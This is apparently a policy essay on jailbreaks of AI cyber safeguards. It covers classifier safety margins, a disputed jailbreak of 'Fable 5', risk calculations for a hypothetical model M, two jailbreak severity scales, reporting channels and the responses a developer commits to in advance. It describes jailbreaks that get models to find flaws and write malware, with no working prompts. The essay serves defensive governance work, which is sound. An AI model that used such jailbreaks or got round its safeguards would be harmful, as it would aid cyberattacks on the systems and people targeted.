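| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
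| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though some get blocked by mistake |

The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. Its more serious categories are narrow harmful jailbreaks, which give an attacker help with one specific dangerous task, and universal jailbreaks.

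A wider margin blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users. Suppose, using invented figures, that M receives a million cybersecurity requests a day, and 100 of them would help an attack. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 95 of the 100 and 0.5% of the harmless requests, or about 5,000. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 of the 100 and 3% of the harmless requests, or about 30,000. The wide margin stops four more harmful requests a day and about 25,000 more harmless ones. It may still be worthwhile, because if attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of 100 attempts per answer instead of 20, and each attempt risks a ban.

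When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user often gets a weaker answer rather than none. This makes a wide margin easier to accept, but it also means the margin restricts access only to capabilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks.

Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, programmers are getting worse service for very little extra safety. The worse service may be justified if the government was right to worry about the jailbreak.

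### What a claim stated in advance would have settled

Suppose Anthropic had published a scoped risk claim for Fable 5 before launch, with the same conditions as M's. One event that would void M's claim is the publication of a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards. Amazon's jailbreak wasn't public and, by Anthropic's account, wasn't universal. Both sides would have known beforehand that a jailbreak like this called for a fix and a closer look but did not by itself void the claim.

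The claim would also have specified a baseline. M's fixed baseline is a world without modern AI models, so the fact that weaker models could have done the same is no defence. But the alternatives available today do matter when deciding whether to suspend a model. Taking Fable 5 offline would prevent few attacks if attackers could get the same help from Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's comparison was therefore a better argument against suspending the model than it would have been for releasing it.

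Somebody had to reproduce the jailbreak and test it on harder targets to find out whether it worked on them, because no claim could have settled that. At first, Anthropic said it had only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak. The government also didn't have to accept the developer's choice of which attackers to consider. M's claim covers a small group with $20,000, but an order against foreign nationals suggests that officials may have been thinking of foreign states. Anthropic could have pointed out that its claim excluded foreign states, but that would have done little to reassure the officials.

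### How long M can stay broken

A public universal jailbreak is much more urgent than Amazon's private one, because every group that wants to misuse M can paste it in. On the developer's invented figures, M adds 0.45 successful attacks a year when all 50 groups have the unguarded model. If the jailbreak works for *d* days, M therefore adds

0.45 × *d*/365

successful attacks. A fix after 7 days keeps this to 0.009, about a sixth of the 0.05 that the developer will tolerate in a year. A fix after 60 days lets it reach 0.074, which is well over the tolerance. If M had stayed available and broken for the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline, it would have added 0.023. The one-month deadline in Clymer and colleagues' safety case would use up about three quarters of the tolerance.

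The tolerance also has to cover groups that find their own jailbreaks. If *p*, the share of groups that can do so, is really 2%, these groups add 0.009 successes a year. M can then have about 34 days of public jailbreaks a year, such as four that last eight days each, without exceeding the tolerance. But if *p* is 10.9%, the highest value consistent with 26 failed attempts, even one full day would exceed it. A developer whose safeguards only just meet the limit would therefore exceed it if a jailbreak became public, however fast the developer responded.

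The calculation assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year and that every group active while the jailbreak works gets all the help it needs. A group that needs M for two months would get only part of that help in a week, so the true figure could be lower. It could also be higher, because news of a jailbreak may attract more groups. If attempts came twice as often while the jailbreak worked, a 7-day jailbreak would add 0.018 successes instead of 0.009. The count of days starts when the jailbreak becomes public, not when the developer hears of it, and answers that attackers have saved remain useful after the fix.

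M's developer can reduce the risk by temporarily widening the safety margin until it has a proper fix. If it blocks all of M's cybersecurity help within a day, the jailbreak adds only about 0.001 successes. Defenders lose that help too, but only until the developer has trained and tested a more precise classifier. This won't work if the jailbreak disguises the subject of the request so well that even a strict classifier lets it through. The developer would then have to restrict M to vetted customers or switch it off.

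Anthropic has promised something similar for the most severe jailbreaks. It will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It hasn't set a deadline for finishing the fix, which is the figure that matters for M's calculation.

### Two ways of rating severity

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic proposed a rating scale so that developers and governments could describe a jailbreak in the same terms. The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), came out in early July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic explicitly modelled CJS on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to rate security flaws. Anthropic is developing the scale with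 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware calls strikingly similar. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks, and both score four things:

| What the scorer judges | CJS draft | Forum's framework (each scored 0 to 3) |
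|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools; 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | 0: no better than existing models or tools; 3: about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0: works on a single vulnerability; higher if it works on more targets and tasks | 0: one action or target; 3: at least two unrelated categories of attack |
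| Ease of use | Higher if it takes less effort and less skill with AI models | 0: an expert has to steer it; 3: a novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of finding | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full score: public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | 0: needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure; 3: anyone can look it up |

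Under the CJS draft, the scorer adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which the scorer can raise if, for example, the jailbreak has produced a serious new flaw in widely used software, no fix is possible soon, or attackers could combine the jailbreak with another known weakness.

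Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in very common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because attackers could find the flaw with any scanner.

In the Forum's framework, capability gain and breadth measure severity, and the two ease scores measure likelihood. The scorer combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and security ratings.

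### One jailbreak on both scales

Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours on M after its release and finds a prompt that gets it to look for flaws in company networks and write malware about as well as it would without safeguards. A novice can paste in the prompt and leave M to work. M's output is competent but not expert, and no other available model matches it. The researcher reports the prompt to the developer in confidence.

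On the Forum's scale, this hypothetical jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, because M performs as well as it would without safeguards. It also scores 3 for breadth and 3 for ease of use. It would probably score 1 or 2 for ease of finding, because it isn't public but took only thirty hours to find, without special access. The total would be 10 or 11 out of 12.

On the CJS scale, breadth and ease of use are also high, but capability gain is below the maximum of 4 because the output isn't expert-level. Ease of finding scores 0 because a trusted reporter is keeping the prompt secret. The jailbreak therefore looks less serious than on the Forum's scale, but posting the prompt online would raise ease of finding to the maximum score.

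The scores' different treatment of secrecy matters most to M's developer. If one researcher found the prompt in 30 hours, a group with 200 hours might well find it too, even if the researcher keeps it secret. The Forum's score better reflects that risk. The CJS score is more useful for deciding what to fix immediately, because nobody is using a secret jailbreak yet, as far as the developer knows.

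The scales also differ in how they score small capability gains. A public, easy and broad jailbreak that made M only slightly more useful than existing tools could get a fairly high CJS total, because the scoring stops only if capability gain is scored zero. The Forum's ceiling would limit the jailbreak's rating.

Neither scale has a separate score for how long a jailbreak keeps working. CNAS proposes one, called "depth", which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single exchange from one that works throughout a long conversation or a task the model carries out as an agent. A jailbreak that fails after three exchanges may be of little use for a cyberattack. The scores for capability gain and ease of use may partly reflect this, but a scorer could easily overlook it.

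Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so ratings will tend to fall as other models improve. This comparison is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but M's developer shouldn't use it to judge whether its release claim still holds, because that claim has a fixed baseline. If three rival models become as dangerous as M, a universal jailbreak of M might drop to CJS-0 while still adding 0.45 successes a year over that baseline.

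### Who should do the scoring

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and count as merely informational. Anthropic may be right, but it ran the comparison, drafted the scale and had a commercial interest in the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to say their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate a successful jailbreak. A researcher whose reward depends on the jailbreak's severity has a reason to overstate it.

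CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, try it on other companies' models, and rate it. The rating would determine the response, which could range from a patch, through wider corrections and identity checks, to cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. In June, this process could have shown officials within days whether weaker models gave the same help. But a government that has already publicly restricted a model has a reason to find that the threat was serious.

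Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third option, an independent clearinghouse. It would rate jailbreaks by a standard rubric written with input from all the leading developers. Outside specialists would check whether the model's output was as dangerous as it looked. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would pay for the bounties, so the clearinghouse would need safeguards against favouring them.

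When a jailbreak is already public, M's developer can't wait for an outside body to rate it. The developer gives it a provisional rating within a day and acts on that rating. An independent scorer then reviews the rating and can raise it. The developer publishes both ratings once the jailbreak is fixed. If the two ratings often differ by two levels, either the scale is too vague or someone isn't applying it honestly.

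### Where to report a jailbreak

A developer can respond to a jailbreak only after learning of it, and many developers make jailbreaks hard to report. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report one. Both companies ran bounty programmes for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, but researchers had to be accepted into them and agree to confidentiality terms that could last indefinitely. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they had such programmes.

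Google pointed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which don't let a user describe a method and don't guarantee a response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since documenting a danger creates a record that could later help someone sue the developer.

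After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a more accessible channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can publish the finding once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that cyber got the better channel because of government pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

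A jailbreak that works on M may also work on competing models, so reporting it to several developers at once matters. Some bounty agreements leave it unclear whether the finder may tell other companies. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much developers use it.

Software companies also have to deal with flaws found after release. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of these flaws, coordinated fixes among the affected companies and then published advisories. The person who finds a flaw usually keeps it private for a few months and can then publish it. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, though it depends on developers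 choosing to take part.

A few months may be far too long to wait when others could easily find the same jailbreak. But confidential reporting helps protect M. If the researcher who spent 30 hours on M has a channel they trust, the developer may be able to fix the jailbreak before any of the 50 groups hears of it. If the developer is slow or doesn't reply, and the researcher gives up and posts the prompt, every group has it that day. M's developer therefore promises to reply within two days and to let researchers publish their findings, without the working prompt, 30 days after a fix.

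### What reopens the decision

Most jailbreaks shouldn't reopen the release decision. With 50 groups trying each year, a single discovery doesn't prove that the developer misjudged its safeguards. If an outsider succeeded in fewer than 200 hours with a customer's access, and the developer counted that person as a 27th red team, the upper bound on *p* would rise from 10.9% to about 16%, above the limit. Counting this way would overstate the risk, because people who try and fail don't usually report it. But the developer should find out how long the jailbreak took and how many others tried.

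METR (2025) gives monitoring after release and updates to the model report their own sections in an example safety framework based on the EU's Code of Practice. M's developer goes further and decides before launch which events will make it act, and how:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak reaches only the safety margin | Fix it in a routine update and keep the decision |
| A private jailbreak gives help with one step of an attack | Fix it, ask the finder to get around the fix, and rerun the static screen |
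| A private universal jailbreak | Fix it within 7 days, rerun the screen and hire five new red teams |
| A public universal jailbreak | Block M's cybersecurity help within a day, treat the claim as void, and restart the tests once there is a fix |
| Account records suggest far more than 50 groups a year | Recalculate the limit on *p*, and restrict access if M no longer meets it |

After a public universal jailbreak, the developer can unblock the cybersecurity help once five of the 26 new teams have failed to break the fixed version, provided M hasn't already used up most of the year's tolerance. At that point *p* is at most 45%, and M would add at most about 0.02 successes if the other 21 teams took five more weeks. That risk is acceptable for a short time. If one of the 21 succeeds, the developer blocks the help again.

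The developer also has to build the controls for these responses before it needs them. Anthropic received an order that applied only to foreign nationals, but it could not identify them, so American users lost access too. If M's developer can already separate vetted customers from the public, and cybersecurity help from everything else, it can restrict one group or one function without cutting off other users or uses.
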